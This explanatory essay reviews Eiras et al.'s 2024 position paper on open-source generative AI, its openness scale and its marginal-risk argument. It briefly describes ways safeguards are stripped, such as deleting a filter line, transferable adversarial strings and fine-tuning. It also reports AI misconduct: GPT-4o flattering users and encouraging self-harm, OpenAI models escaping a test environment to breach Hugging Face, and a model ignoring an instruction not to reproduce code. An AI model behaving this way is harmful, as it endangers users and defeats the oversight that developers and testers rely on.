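# Eiras et al. (2024) on the risks and opportunities of open-source generative AI

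## The paper, its authors and what it claims

*Position: Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* is about whether AI developers should let anyone download the models they build. Francisco Eiras, Aleksandar Petrov, Philip Torr, Jakob Foerster and 20 co-authors, led from the University of Oxford, posted it online in April 2024. It was then published in the proceedings of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. It is a position paper and reports no experiment. It argues that developers should be free to release generative models of roughly 2024's ability, and that others should encourage them to do so with care. A longer companion paper, *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), followed a month later. It extended the case to far more capable AI and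 drew stronger conclusions about policy.

### Models, weights and release

A generative model is a program that produces new content, such as text or images, in response to a request. The chatbot ChatGPT runs on one. To make a model like ChatGPT's, a developer trains it on an enormous amount of text until it predicts the next word well, then trains it further to give answers that people rate highly. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, put the computing cost of training a leading model at $10 million to $100 million. The resulting weights usually fit in a file smaller than 256 gigabytes. Anyone who has the file and knows the model's design needs only a fairly simple program to run the model.

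The choice between open and closed release is therefore mostly about whether to release that file. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and usually offers access through an online service, where it can filter requests, watch for misuse and cut off users. Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, it cannot take them back, and anyone can download them, run them on their own hardware and change the model's behaviour by fine-tuning (training it a little more on a smaller set of data).

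Models can also be partly open. A developer can publish the weights but keep the training data secret, or publish the code but withhold the weights, which is why the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models* treats openness as a spectrum. In the companion paper, Eiras and colleagues use "open source" to mean the release of everything, including weights and data, unless they state otherwise. Both papers include a scale for measuring how far real models fall short of that.

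Much of the argument also depends on marginal risk, which is the risk that open release adds beyond what closed models and existing tools already make possible. If a criminal could do the same damage with a search engine, the marginal risk of an open model is small, even if its output looks alarming. The concept is harder to apply than to define. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, built a framework for assessing marginal risk and found that research at the time was insufficient to establish it for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.

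### The debate of 2023 and early 2024

On 18 July 2023 Meta released the weights of its language model Llama 2, free for research and commercial use. Meta (2023) said it did so mainly to benefit businesses and researchers who could not afford to build their own models, and because openness would make models safer. A whole community could stress-test them and fix the problems it found. Confino (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*, contrasted this with OpenAI, which had once released its models openly but had since backed away from the practice as "just not wise".

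Seger and colleagues, a large group led from the Centre for the Governance of AI, made the fullest case for caution. They agreed that open source had been a great net benefit for ordinary software, but doubted that the benefit would carry over to highly capable models. Publishing the code of a normal program tends to help defenders more than attackers, since many people look for flaws and the repairs are often simple. With highly capable models, the group expected attackers to gain more, because finding flaws takes time and money, the fixes are often not straightforward, and nobody can make downstream users install them.

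Safeguards are also easy to remove once the weights are public. Technical researchers had told Seger and colleagues that a user could remove the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator, by deleting a single line of code. Fine-tuning takes more skill, but by their estimate a graduate course in machine learning is enough. Open weights can also make closed models less safe. Researchers had used the weights of two open models to generate strings of characters that bypass a model's refusals, and the same strings worked on closed models, including GPT-4 and Claude.

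Seger and colleagues drew a fairly narrow conclusion from this. They thought the models of 2023 arguably did not yet pose extreme risks, by which they meant significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. They asked developers and governments to accept that *some* future models would be too risky to release, "at least initially", and to judge each case by a risk assessment that takes fine-tuning into account. In the meantime, developers could release models in stages or give researchers and auditors controlled access. They also wanted shared standards for which components to release, and governments ready to enforce safety measures when the stakes are high. The ICML paper cites their work as an example of calls to keep generative AI closed, which makes their position sound more sweeping than it is.

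The EU was also completing its AI Act, which set lighter duties for most open-source models, and President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to share safety-test results with the US government.

### How the paper came about

On the day it released Llama 2, Meta launched the Open Innovation AI Research Community, a programme for academics. According to the programme's page, the first workshop was held in London in November 2023, and a working group met in New York in March 2024 to finish its paper. The page mixes up the two papers, as it describes this one as accepted at ICML but links to the companion paper. In both papers the authors thank Meta for travel grants, logistical help and organising the workshop where the work began. They add that Meta "had no editorial input" and that the views are not the company's.

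Both papers also include a disclaimer that not every author holds every view in the text, which is believable for a group this size. The companion paper has 25 authors, ten of them at Oxford and the others at institutions including a think tank in Rio de Janeiro and the Berklee College of Music.

Two of the authors had their own links with Meta. Trevor Darrell of Berkeley signed a statement supporting the company's "open approach to today's AI", which Meta (2023) published around the release of Llama 2. Foerster worked as a research scientist at Facebook AI Research before he joined the University of Oxford in 2021, according to the university's *Jakob Foerster* page. In an undated interview, the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Deep RL and future AI*, he says that he recently returned to Meta part-time and that he believes open science is good for the world.

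Meta clearly had a stake in the debate over open models. It wanted the research community's feedback on its approach to open source, and research that would support its future models. In March 2024, the month the working group met in New York, Meta (2024) also told the US government that support for open models would make American technology the standard on which the world's developers build. A defence of open release from university researchers was therefore useful to Meta.

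None of this makes the arguments wrong. The help Eiras and colleagues declare from Meta is travel and logistics, and the individual grants they list come largely from public bodies such as the UK's research councils. In the companion paper they also criticise Meta's own Llama 2, as an example of a relatively open model with too little transparency about its data. Bias seems likelier to have come from how the group was selected than from Meta editing the work. Academics who apply to a Meta programme on open models and are accepted probably favour open models already, and may not look for the best objections to them.

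Eiras et al. suggest in the ICML paper that others exaggerate the risks of open models, "possibly motivated by the economic interests of market leaders". That is a fair suspicion, and it applies equally to a company that gains from openness.

### Three stages

The authors do not defend open release for all time. They divide the development of generative AI into three stages and define them by adoption and capability, with no dates attached. The companion paper sets them out like this:

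- **Near term:** early use and exploration of existing technology, with growing investment and much experimentation.
- **Mid term:** widespread adoption and scaling of that same technology. More resources bring more benefit and more risk along a predictable curve, but capabilities do not radically improve. The authors expected more "agentic" systems at this stage, meaning models that carry out tasks and do more than answer questions.
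- **Long term:** the period after a technological advance that creates dramatically greater capabilities. The advance might be a new paradigm for AI, or a much more efficient use of data.

The mid term thus ends only when the advance comes, and Eiras and colleagues accept that it may never end. They do not give a test for recognising the advance, such as a score or a list of abilities. This is a weakness, because years of steady scaling could add up to a very large gain in ability without any single identifiable breakthrough.

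Eiras and colleagues hardly disagree with Seger and colleagues about the models of 2023 and 2024. Seger and colleagues, however, thought it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to bring extreme risks. If developers build that generation by scaling up existing methods, it falls in the mid term, where the ICML paper supports release. The disagreement therefore depends on how far scaling can go before models become dangerous, and Eiras and colleagues assume an answer in how they define their stages. This forecast matters for open models almost as soon as it does for closed ones. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed models.

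In the impact statement of the ICML paper, Eiras et al. warn that their risk assessment rests on "fundamental assumptions" and needs re-evaluation if "disruptive unpredictable changes" violate them. Their thesis therefore holds only while those assumptions do, but they do not say who should check them, or when.

### The thesis and its limits

In the ICML paper, Eiras et al. argue that developers should be "allowed and encouraged" to release near-term and mid-term models responsibly because, they say, many benefits come only through open release and for-profit companies often overstate the risks. They reject the claim that open generative AI is fundamentally unsafe, which they believe discourages other developers from releasing anything. To counter it, they dispute four common beliefs about the advantages of closed models. They also advise developers on how to release models responsibly, covering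 matters such as data transparency and testing before release.

Eiras et al. argue that open release should always be voluntary, and they support it only "in as much as it makes economic sense" for the developer. They reason that models are expensive to build and that forcing companies to give them away would endanger the investment that produces them. They hope for a better balance between open and closed models and do not expect every model to be open.

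The economic limit is slightly at odds with the list of benefits, because much of what the authors value in openness, such as outside research and help for poorer countries, goes to people other than the developer. A company that releases models only when doing so is profitable will release less than those benefits seem to justify. The authors reply that forcing companies to release models would do more harm, but they do not argue this at length.

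Their position on regulation shifted between versions. The abstract of the April preprint predicts that the regulation then under discussion "is likely to put at risk the budding field of open-source Generative AI". In the proceedings, the abstract of *Position* instead reads, "While regulation is important, it is key that it does not put at risk" that field. This later version accepts the need for rules and asks lawmakers to write them carefully, which is much easier to agree with. The companion paper, posted in May, has the earlier, stronger wording.

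### The companion paper and the long term

Eiras and colleagues describe the companion paper as an extension of the ICML paper. In it, they go further on policy, opposing restrictions on open-source development and seeking to shield developers from liability for most misuse. They also defend open release in the long term, which the ICML paper does not do.

That defence concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system that performs well on a wide range of cognitive tasks. They expect AGI to escape control, whether its weights are open or closed, if it arrives before anyone has achieved "technical alignment", their term for making an AI system behave as its creators and providers intend. They argue that openness would help solve alignment in time because many more scientists could work on it, and because researchers who study open models would spot failures early,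 perhaps early enough to delay a dangerous system. If alignment does succeed, they worry that a single company or government with an aligned AGI would be very hard for anyone else to check. Open release would let regulators, consumers and rival firms use AGI to protect their own interests and so preserve a balance of power.

The main weakness of the long-term argument is that it is speculative, as Eiras et al. concede. They call discussion of the risks and opportunities of AGI "highly speculative", yet by the end of the paper they describe open models as "key to avoiding existential risk", and nothing in between justifies the change of tone. As precedents they cite companies accused of putting profit before people's wellbeing, such as cigarette makers and drug manufacturers. These are good reasons to distrust a single owner of AGI, but they do not show that many owners would keep one another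 in check. That would require defence to keep pace with attack once everyone has the same tools, and Seger and colleagues expected defence to fall behind for highly capable models. The definition is also a problem, because an AGI that anyone can align to their own interests will serve criminals as readily as regulators. The case for releasing near-term and mid-term models does not depend on the long-term argument, so a reader can reject that argument and still accept the ICML paper.

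## How open the models were, and which benefits depend on it

*Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras et al., ICML 2024) measures how open a model is by grading each part of it separately. The companion paper uses the same scale.

### Grading a model part by part

The scale divides a language model into twelve parts, following the order in which a developer builds and releases it. Training has three stages: pre-training on mostly uncurated text, supervised fine-tuning on a much smaller set of high-quality examples, and alignment. Alignment here means only adapting the model to a purpose such as chat, often by training it on people's choices between pairs of answers. Each stage has its own code and data, which makes six parts. Evaluation adds four more: code and data for general tests, and code and data for automatic safety tests. The last two parts,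 for deployment, are the inference code, which runs the finished model, and the weights, which the authors count as data.

Every part gets a grade from 1 (closed) to 5 (open), with a C for code and a D for data. C1 and D1 mean that the developer has released nothing, while C5 and D5 mean that anyone can use the part without restriction. The grades in between depend mostly on the licence, which earns one point for each "yes" to five questions:

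- May people use the part for research?
- May they use it for any commercial purpose?
- May they modify it as they wish, if they give notice?
- May they hold copyright in what they make from it?
- May they release what they make under a different licence?

For code, a score of 0 or 1 gives C2, 2 or 3 gives C3, 4 gives C4, and 5 gives C5. For data, every licence that scores from 0 to 3 gets D3, because D2 is reserved for data available only through a paid online service.

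Eiras et al. read Meta's licence for Llama 2, for example, as permitting research, commercial use and copyright in derived work, but not letting people modify the model as they wish or release derived work under another licence. That earns 3 points out of 5, so the inference code is graded C3 and the weights D3. The point for commercial use is generous, since the licence sets a limit of 700 million monthly active users, but losing it would not change either grade. Meta did not release the code or data for any of the three training stages, so those six parts are graded C1 or D1.

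The weights of Llama 2 and OPT, an earlier Meta model, are both graded D3, but a company can build a product on Llama 2 and not on OPT, because OPT's licence scores only 1 point and permits nothing beyond research. More oddly, GPT-4's weights are graded D2, and so count as "semi-open", because people can pay to use the model, even though OpenAI does not let anyone download it.

Documentation does not raise a model's score on this scale, as Eiras and colleagues acknowledge. The developers of Falcon and GLM-130B described their models' training in detail and OpenAI did not for GPT-4, yet all three models are rated C1 for pre-training code.

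### What the survey found

Eiras et al. graded 40 language models from 2019 to 2023 for the ICML paper. They chose models with many academic citations, many recent downloads from Hugging Face (the main website for sharing open models), or a high score on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They also added some others for diversity. The companion paper covers 45 models, adding five from March and April 2024. These are mostly prominent models and not a random sample, so the proportions may not represent the field as a whole.

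In both papers, Eiras and colleagues report a rough balance between open and closed weights, and a strong skew towards closed training data and safety tests. The companion paper's introduction contradicts this by describing a "notable skew towards closed source in model weights". Their tables support the rough balance. In the ICML paper's table, 23 of the 40 models had downloadable weights. Alignment data was much less open. Only nine models have a grade for it, and eight of those grades are D1. The exception is an early Anthropic model whose weights are closed.

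The tables also show how quickly developers stopped sharing pre-training data. Most of the older open-weight models, such as T5 and Pythia, come with open pre-training data. Of the companion paper's nine open-weight models from July 2023 to April 2024, only Falcon does.

### Openness and performance

In the companion paper, Eiras and colleagues also found that closed models outperform open ones. They plotted each model's Chatbot Arena score against the share of its parts that are closed, and the most open models scored lowest. T5 scored 877 and Pythia 896. Llama 3, which has open weights but closed training code and pre-training data, scored 1,210, and GPT-4 scored 1,259.

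The most open models are also old and small, so these numbers do not show that openness makes a model worse. Google released T5 in October 2019, and its largest version has 11 billion parameters (weights). Llama 3 came out in April 2024 and has 70 billion. A model of T5's age and size would probably perform worse than Llama 3 under any licence.

The rest of the table also fits the claim poorly. The lowest score, 804, belongs to Meta's first LLaMA, which was less open than T5 or Pythia. PaLM, a closed Google model with 540 billion parameters, scored 1,010, below the open-weight Llama 2 at 1,089. A fair test would compare models of similar age and size, but only 17 of the 45 models have a score. It seems more likely that developers became more secretive in the same years that models improved, perhaps because better models were worth more money.

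### Twelve benefits and two harms

In a chart in the companion paper, Eiras and colleagues list twelve benefits and two harms of open release in the near and mid term. The harms are that people can make open models produce unsafe content, and that a developer cannot withdraw or update a model after release.

Research is the benefit with the clearest examples. Researchers who have a model's weights can study its internal workings, whereas closed services often hide even the model's probabilities for each possible next word. Eiras et al. credit open models with helping researchers develop direct preference optimisation, a way to train a model on human preferences that needs less computation. Safety researchers can also search open datasets for toxic material and build safeguards that others can reuse.

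Open models appeal to companies and other organisations because they can lower costs and give more control. The weights are often free, but organisations still have to pay for the staff and computers to run them, and Eiras et al. (2024) cite cost comparisons in which large organisations with specific requirements gained far more than small ones. Control is a stronger reason to choose an open model. The provider of a closed model can change or remove it without warning, while a hospital or bank that runs its own copy of an open model decides when to update it and keeps its data in-house.

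Open models may also serve people whom the big developers neglect. Eiras et al. argue that closed models are often too expensive for organisations in low-income countries and work poorly in their languages, and that communities could adapt an open model to their own needs. Their examples include Latxa, a model for Basque, and LeoLM, a model for German. Neither model comes from a poor country, so the examples show that adaptation is possible but not that it reaches the people who need it most. Eiras et al. also want more research on how far fine-tuning can correct a model's biases.

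The case for openness is weaker on trust, copyright and energy. Eiras et al. cite a survey in which 61% of people were ambivalent about AI or unwilling to trust it. They argue that transparency would help, but concede that most people cannot understand technical documents. They also expect disclosure of training data to reduce copyright disputes. Disclosure could just as easily start disputes, and the ICML paper notes that researchers who probe open models for misused material may trigger class-action lawsuits. On energy, they reason that sharing a finished model saves others from training their own. That is plausible, but free access also leads more people to run models, and neither paper includes an estimate of the net effect.

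The count of twelve benefits and two harms doesn't measure how large or how likely each effect is, and one serious harm could outweigh a dozen small benefits. The totals also depend on how the paper groups the effects. At least three of the benefits (customisation, innovation by developers, and serving diverse communities) come largely from the ability to fine-tune a model, while "unsafe content" is a single entry that covers scams, harassment and disinformation. Merging those benefits and splitting that harm would change the totals even though the effects stayed the same.

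Besides the chart, Eiras et al. rely on the argument that openness adds little risk. If they are right, even modest benefits would be enough to justify openness.

### Which benefits need more than weights

The listed benefits are those of full release, but most prominent developers in 2023 and 2024 released much less. It therefore matters which benefits remain when people get only the weights.

| Benefit | What weights alone make possible | What needs training data or code |
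|---|---|---|
| Research | Studying a model's internal workings and testing new fine-tuning methods | Reproducing the model and tracing its behaviour to its training data |
| Cost and control | Running a private copy that nobody else can change | Little |
| Languages and communities | Fine-tuning on local text | Checking which groups the original data left out |
| Safety research | Testing the model and adding safeguards | Searching the data for toxic material |
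| Trust | Independent tests of behaviour | Inspecting what the model learned from |
| Copyright | Prompting the model to repeat memorised text | Knowing which works the developer used |
| Energy | Reusing a finished model | Finding waste in the training process |

Most of the practical benefits remain when developers do not disclose what went into a model. Many of the lost benefits concern accountability, because outsiders cannot check it. Eiras and colleagues acknowledge this in the ICML paper, writing that getting the full benefits would require developers to significantly change how they release models.

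Eiras et al. (2024) in effect make two arguments. One is for open-weight releases like Llama 2, and is based on customisation, control and some kinds of research. The other is for fuller releases, which few large developers were making. Evidence for fuller releases should not count in favour of releasing weights alone.

### Other ways to measure openness

In *Rethinking open source generative AI*, Liesenfeld and Dingemanse (2024) similarly audited 40 text generators whose makers describe them as open, with ChatGPT as a closed point of comparison. They scored each model on 14 dimensions, giving 1 point for open, half a point for partial and 0 for closed, and added up the points. Unlike Eiras and colleagues, they gave credit for documentation, such as peer-reviewed papers and descriptions of the data.

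For roughly the bottom third of the models, developers released the weights and little or nothing else, and some of these models were barely more open than ChatGPT. Models from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Cohere and Mistral all ranked low. BloomZ, from the BigScience research project, ranked near the top because its makers released their training code and documented their data in detail. Meta described Llama 2's data only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources". The two teams used different scales but reached much the same view of Llama 2, which makes the finding more believable.

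Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also showed that how many text generators look open depends on the measure. Almost half do if only the weights count, but only a handful do if the test is openness about instruction tuning, the further training that turns a model into a useful chatbot. They use the term "open-washing" for claiming credit for openness while withholding what outsiders would need to scrutinise the model.

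The Open Source Initiative, which approves open-source software licences, has its own definition of open-source AI. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) summarises it: people must be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. Developers must provide "sufficiently detailed information" about their training data, but do not have to release all of it. The companion paper's definition is stricter on this point and calls for the data itself. The Open Source Initiative does not recognise Llama 2 as open source.

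*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 components and sorts models into three classes. Only the highest class requires datasets, but all three require an open licence for every required component. BLOOM, the model on which BloomZ builds, doesn't qualify for any class because the licence for its weights forbids certain harmful uses. Eiras and colleagues give the same weights D4, one step below the top. A licence that tries to prevent harm can thus keep a model from counting as open, which is awkward for anyone who wants releases to be both open and responsible.

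### Open models in 2025 and 2026

Since the two papers appeared, the gap between open weights and full openness has grown. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. The share of downloads going to models with available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. In 2025, models with undisclosed training data overtook fully open ones in downloads for the first time. Part of the fall is probably due to a change in the kinds of models people download. Most early downloads were of small models that classify or index text, and the large text generators came later.

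*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern when it scored 13 developers out of 100 for how much they disclose about building their models and how people use them. Among the developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which have far more influence, averaged 30. The average for all 13 companies, open and closed, was just under 41. IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can release its weights and be transparent about the rest, but the three most influential open developers have mostly chosen not to do both. DeepSeek, for instance, released the weights and training methods of its R1 model but not the training data, according to Smith and colleagues.

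The evidence on use supports Eiras and colleagues more, at least for benefits that need only the weights. Longpre and colleagues found that, in the year to August 2025, three groups that repackage other developers' models, often compressing them to run on smaller machines, accounted for over 22% of downloads of models less than a year old. People clearly adapt open models on a large scale. Control of the field has also spread beyond the American companies that once dominated it, with Chinese developers accounting for 17.1% of those downloads and American developers for 15.8%.

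Downloads are only a rough guide to use, since one download might serve a million customers or none. Longpre and colleagues also cite research in which closed models accounted for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue, even though open models cost about a sixth as much to deploy.

*Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) gives some of the reasons. It studies r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models locally, through 134 posts and their comments, drawn from a collection that runs to January 2025. Members wanted models that would not change without notice, and they wanted to keep private data on their own machines. One used a model for therapy work that required patient confidentiality. Another calculated that processing a large batch of text locally cost $20 in electricity, compared with $400 through the cheapest online service. Many also liked models without safety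 filters, a flexibility that the companion paper lists as a harm.

Members disagreed about whether releasing the weights is enough to make a model open. Some insisted on the training data and code as well. Others saw little use in these because hardly anyone can afford to retrain a large model, and one called the source of a language model "economically useless". The benefits that depend on open data matter little to this second group.

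Lee and colleagues also recorded what puts people off, including difficult installation and weaker performance. Some members found that closed models handled a range of languages better, the reverse of what Eiras and colleagues hoped for. The members are enthusiasts, many with their own hardware, and their experience may not match that of a small organisation in a low-income country. But if people this skilled struggle with installation and languages, such an organisation will need a lot of help before free weights are much use to it.

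## The argument that openness adds little risk

Both papers admit two harms: open models can produce unsafe content, and they cannot be recalled once released. Hugging Face already hosts many "uncensored" models, which people have altered to follow any instruction. A developer can change a model's licence after release, but Eiras and colleagues accept in the ICML paper that some honest users will never hear of the change and malicious users will ignore it.

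In the companion paper, Eiras and colleagues suggest that the second harm fades with time, since attackers will lose interest in old open models as better, more closely monitored closed models appear. That seems optimistic, because someone planning a crime may prefer a slightly worse model that nobody monitors, and developers keep releasing new open models too.

### Four beliefs about closed models

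Both papers defend openness mainly by disputing four common beliefs about closed models, in nearly the same words. They phrase three of these beliefs in absolute terms ("inherently", "always" and "all"), so a few counterexamples can easily refute those three.

Eiras et al. dispute the claim that closed models have inherently stronger safeguards. They concede that several studies found fewer safety problems in closed models, but reply that people can still get past the safeguards with carefully worded requests, or by fine-tuning a closed model through the developer's paid service. This proves that closed models are not safe, but not that they fail as often or as badly as open ones, and the studies Eiras et al. cite suggest that they do not. Eiras et al. expect the difference to shrink, but one reason they give in the companion paper is that attacks on safeguards will get stronger, which would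 make closed models less safe without making open ones any safer.

**Developers can usually cut off access to a closed model if they keep the weights on their own servers.** They may not be able to if the weights leak, as when an early customer leaked a model from the French company Mistral, or if the model runs on the customer's own machines. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) give an example of a developer acting in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it released openly and which people were downloading over 3 million times a month. Casper and colleagues do not report a similar fault in gpt-oss-120b, so the comparison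 shows that OpenAI lost a remedy, not that anyone was harmed as a result.

**Regulation can make the developers of closed models safer.** Eiras et al. point to closed models that were poorly safeguarded or deliberately misaligned, to criminals who build and sell their own, and to the costs that regulation adds for honest users. These points show that rules do not reach everyone, which is true of most rules, but not that rules fail to make the large developers they do reach safer. Open release can also help criminals by saving them the cost of building a model from scratch. Casper et al. cite research that found open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks.

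Eiras et al. (2024) are more convincing when they reject the claim that the provider must solve every safety problem. Whether a model causes harm depends on who uses it and what else they have, and internet providers, social media companies and the police all help to prevent harm. Some users would also have done the same damage without the model. But if safety depends on several layers of protection, that is a reason to keep the provider's layer too, and open release removes most of it.

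Casper and colleagues point out that users can remove an open model's filters and trained safeguards, as Seger and colleagues had also warned, and that thousands of altered text models with disabled safeguards are already in circulation. They add that nobody can monitor all the copies, and that when a model has passed through many hands it is hard to say who is responsible for what it does. Users can undo any safeguard with enough fine-tuning, so developers can at best make this slow and expensive.

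Casper and colleagues credit open models with enabling safety research and spreading power more widely, and they do not oppose open release. Several of the fine-tuning attacks they cite worked on closed models through paid services, as Eiras et al. had said. The two groups mostly agree on the facts but differ on how much it matters that a closed developer can respond after something goes wrong.

### What a fair test of marginal risk requires

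Kapoor and colleagues offer a way to settle such disputes for one type of misuse at a time. Their framework has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this harm already occurs without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm, given those defences.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition.
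6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found that most did not clearly assess marginal risk. People who warn about open models therefore still have to provide evidence that openness adds risk.

The framework places equal demands on defenders of openness, who have to show that existing defences would work against the new version of the threat and state what they are assuming about future models. A lack of evidence for added risk does not show that the added risk is small. Kapoor and colleagues also ask analysts to examine how well closed safeguards work instead of presuming that closed release is safe, which supports Eiras et al.'s first point above. The four rebuttals address only part of the fourth step, because they compare open models with closed ones without estimating how much harm either causes.

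### Informational and material threats

The companion paper goes further and rates existing defences against each threat. Eiras and colleagues divide threats into informational ones, such as fraud and disinformation, which take place mostly online, and material ones, such as nuclear and biological weapons, which require physical goods. They argue that the main obstacle to a material attack is getting controlled materials and equipment, and that AI helps little with this. Large informational attacks also leave traces, such as unusual network traffic or huge numbers of fake accounts.

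Their table rates the safeguards against each threat "at scale", meaning against thousands or millions of people, and the skills and resources an attacker needs. The main entries are these:

| Threat | Existing safeguards at scale | Needed to attack an individual | Needed to attack at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial fraud | Excellent | Low to medium | Very high |
| Cyberattack | Excellent | Medium | Very high |
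| Disinformation | Excellent | Low | Very high |
| Deepfakes | Excellent | Low | Very high |
| Intellectual property | Good | Medium | Very high |
| Nuclear weapon | Excellent | Medium | Very high |
| Biological or chemical weapon | Very good | Medium | Very high |

Eiras et al. call this a qualitative analysis and do not explain how they arrived at the ratings. Some ratings are hard to interpret, such as the "Medium" rating for the skills and resources needed to attack an individual with a nuclear weapon. A bigger problem is that the table has no rating for how well safeguards protect individuals, although it shows individuals as much easier to attack.

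### Deepfakes and abuse imagery

That omission matters most for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio of real people. The "Excellent" rating is based on network monitoring and other defences against coordinated mass distribution. It may be fair for a fake video meant to swing an election, but a fake sexual image of a classmate or colleague can cause harm after reaching a dozen people, and network monitoring would not detect it.

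Kapoor and colleagues identified this as a case with clear marginal risk three months before the companion paper appeared. The harm predates open models. People had long used Photoshop for it, and users of one Telegram bot had made over 100,000 sexualised images of women with older techniques. Open models made it worse because people could fine-tune them to depict a specific person and share the fine-tuned model with others who had no technical skill. Many of these models run on an ordinary laptop or phone. Developers of closed image models can block such requests, but users of open models can easily get round any restriction.

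Later evidence supports the same conclusion. Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation (a British charity that works to remove child abuse imagery from the internet) among others, report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The claim that openness adds little risk is wrong for this kind of harm. Both papers by Eiras et al. mention sexually explicit content as a risk, but the threat table has no row for it.

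### Cyberattacks

In the companion paper, Eiras and colleagues argue that open models add little cybersecurity risk for two reasons. The first is that models do poorly outside their training data, so they are bad at finding new flaws in software. There was "no evidence to date", they write, that models could find the most valuable kind, which the software's makers do not know about. The second is that attacks based on known flaws work only on computers whose owners have not installed updates, and finding those computers takes a broad search of the internet that defenders easily detect.

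The first reason did not hold for long. In early 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude had found more than 500 previously unknown flaws in well-tested open-source software. In a separate two-week project with Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws, 14 of them high-severity. Claude is a closed model and Anthropic was working with the defenders, so these results are evidence of what AI can do, but not yet of the risk added by releasing models openly.

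Open-weight models have since come close. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, trained specifically to find security flaws. It delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to strengthen the safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In October the research group Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for Firefox into working attacks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cost at roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. Mozilla had published these fixes but not yet delivered them to users, so every user was still exposed. This also undermines the companion paper's second reason, because an attacker with such a tool does not need to find the few people who forgot to update.

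Other tests of GLM-5.3 are more mixed. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that, in tests by the security firm Irregular, the model completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once and refused none of the offensive tasks. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a different assessment. In tests by Anthropic, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's restricted model Mythos. Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 had reproduced code from memory after being told not to, so its scores on tests built from known flaws may be too high.

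There is less evidence of real attacks. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports a finding by the Taiwanese firm TeamT5 that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI, including DeepSeek and other open models. TeamT5 could not always tell which model the groups used. The groups are also experienced and have government support, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that in June hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get past the safeguards of the earlier GLM-5.2, but this doesn't show that they used the model in attacks.

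Open models have helped defenders too. According to *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026), two of OpenAI's closed models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate and contain the breach. This is a strong example for Eiras et al. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. Hugging Face's success is little evidence that a hospital with old computers and a small technical staff could defend itself with an open model.

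### Biological risk

The companion paper is more persuasive on biology, where it argues that AI is even less useful to an attacker. Laboratory work requires expensive, monitored materials and equipment, and most of the useful information is already public. Two early studies cited by Kapoor and colleagues found that language models gave people little more access to dangerous information than the internet did. The companion paper makes an exception for specialised biological models and recommends that their developers limit access where possible.

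Models have improved a great deal since then. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that leading models outperform PhD-level experts on some chemistry and biology tasks, though this finding is not specific to open-weight models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it used for comparison.

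Both results weaken the argument that the information is available elsewhere, because patient, expert tutoring is more useful than a collection of papers. But neither shows that an open model has helped anyone build a weapon, and the physical obstacles to building one remain. A partial remedy is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Casper and colleagues report that this has substantially reduced some models' knowledge of biological threats, although one attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering may be harder for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

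### How far open models trail closed ones

The ICML paper sets aside catastrophic risks such as chemical warfare as "not a substantial concern for existing models given their limited capabilities". How long that holds for open models depends on how quickly they catch up with closed ones.

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that, in cybersecurity, the best open-weight model (GLM-5.3) was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated a lag of about four months for the same model, according to AsiaOne. For general ability, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

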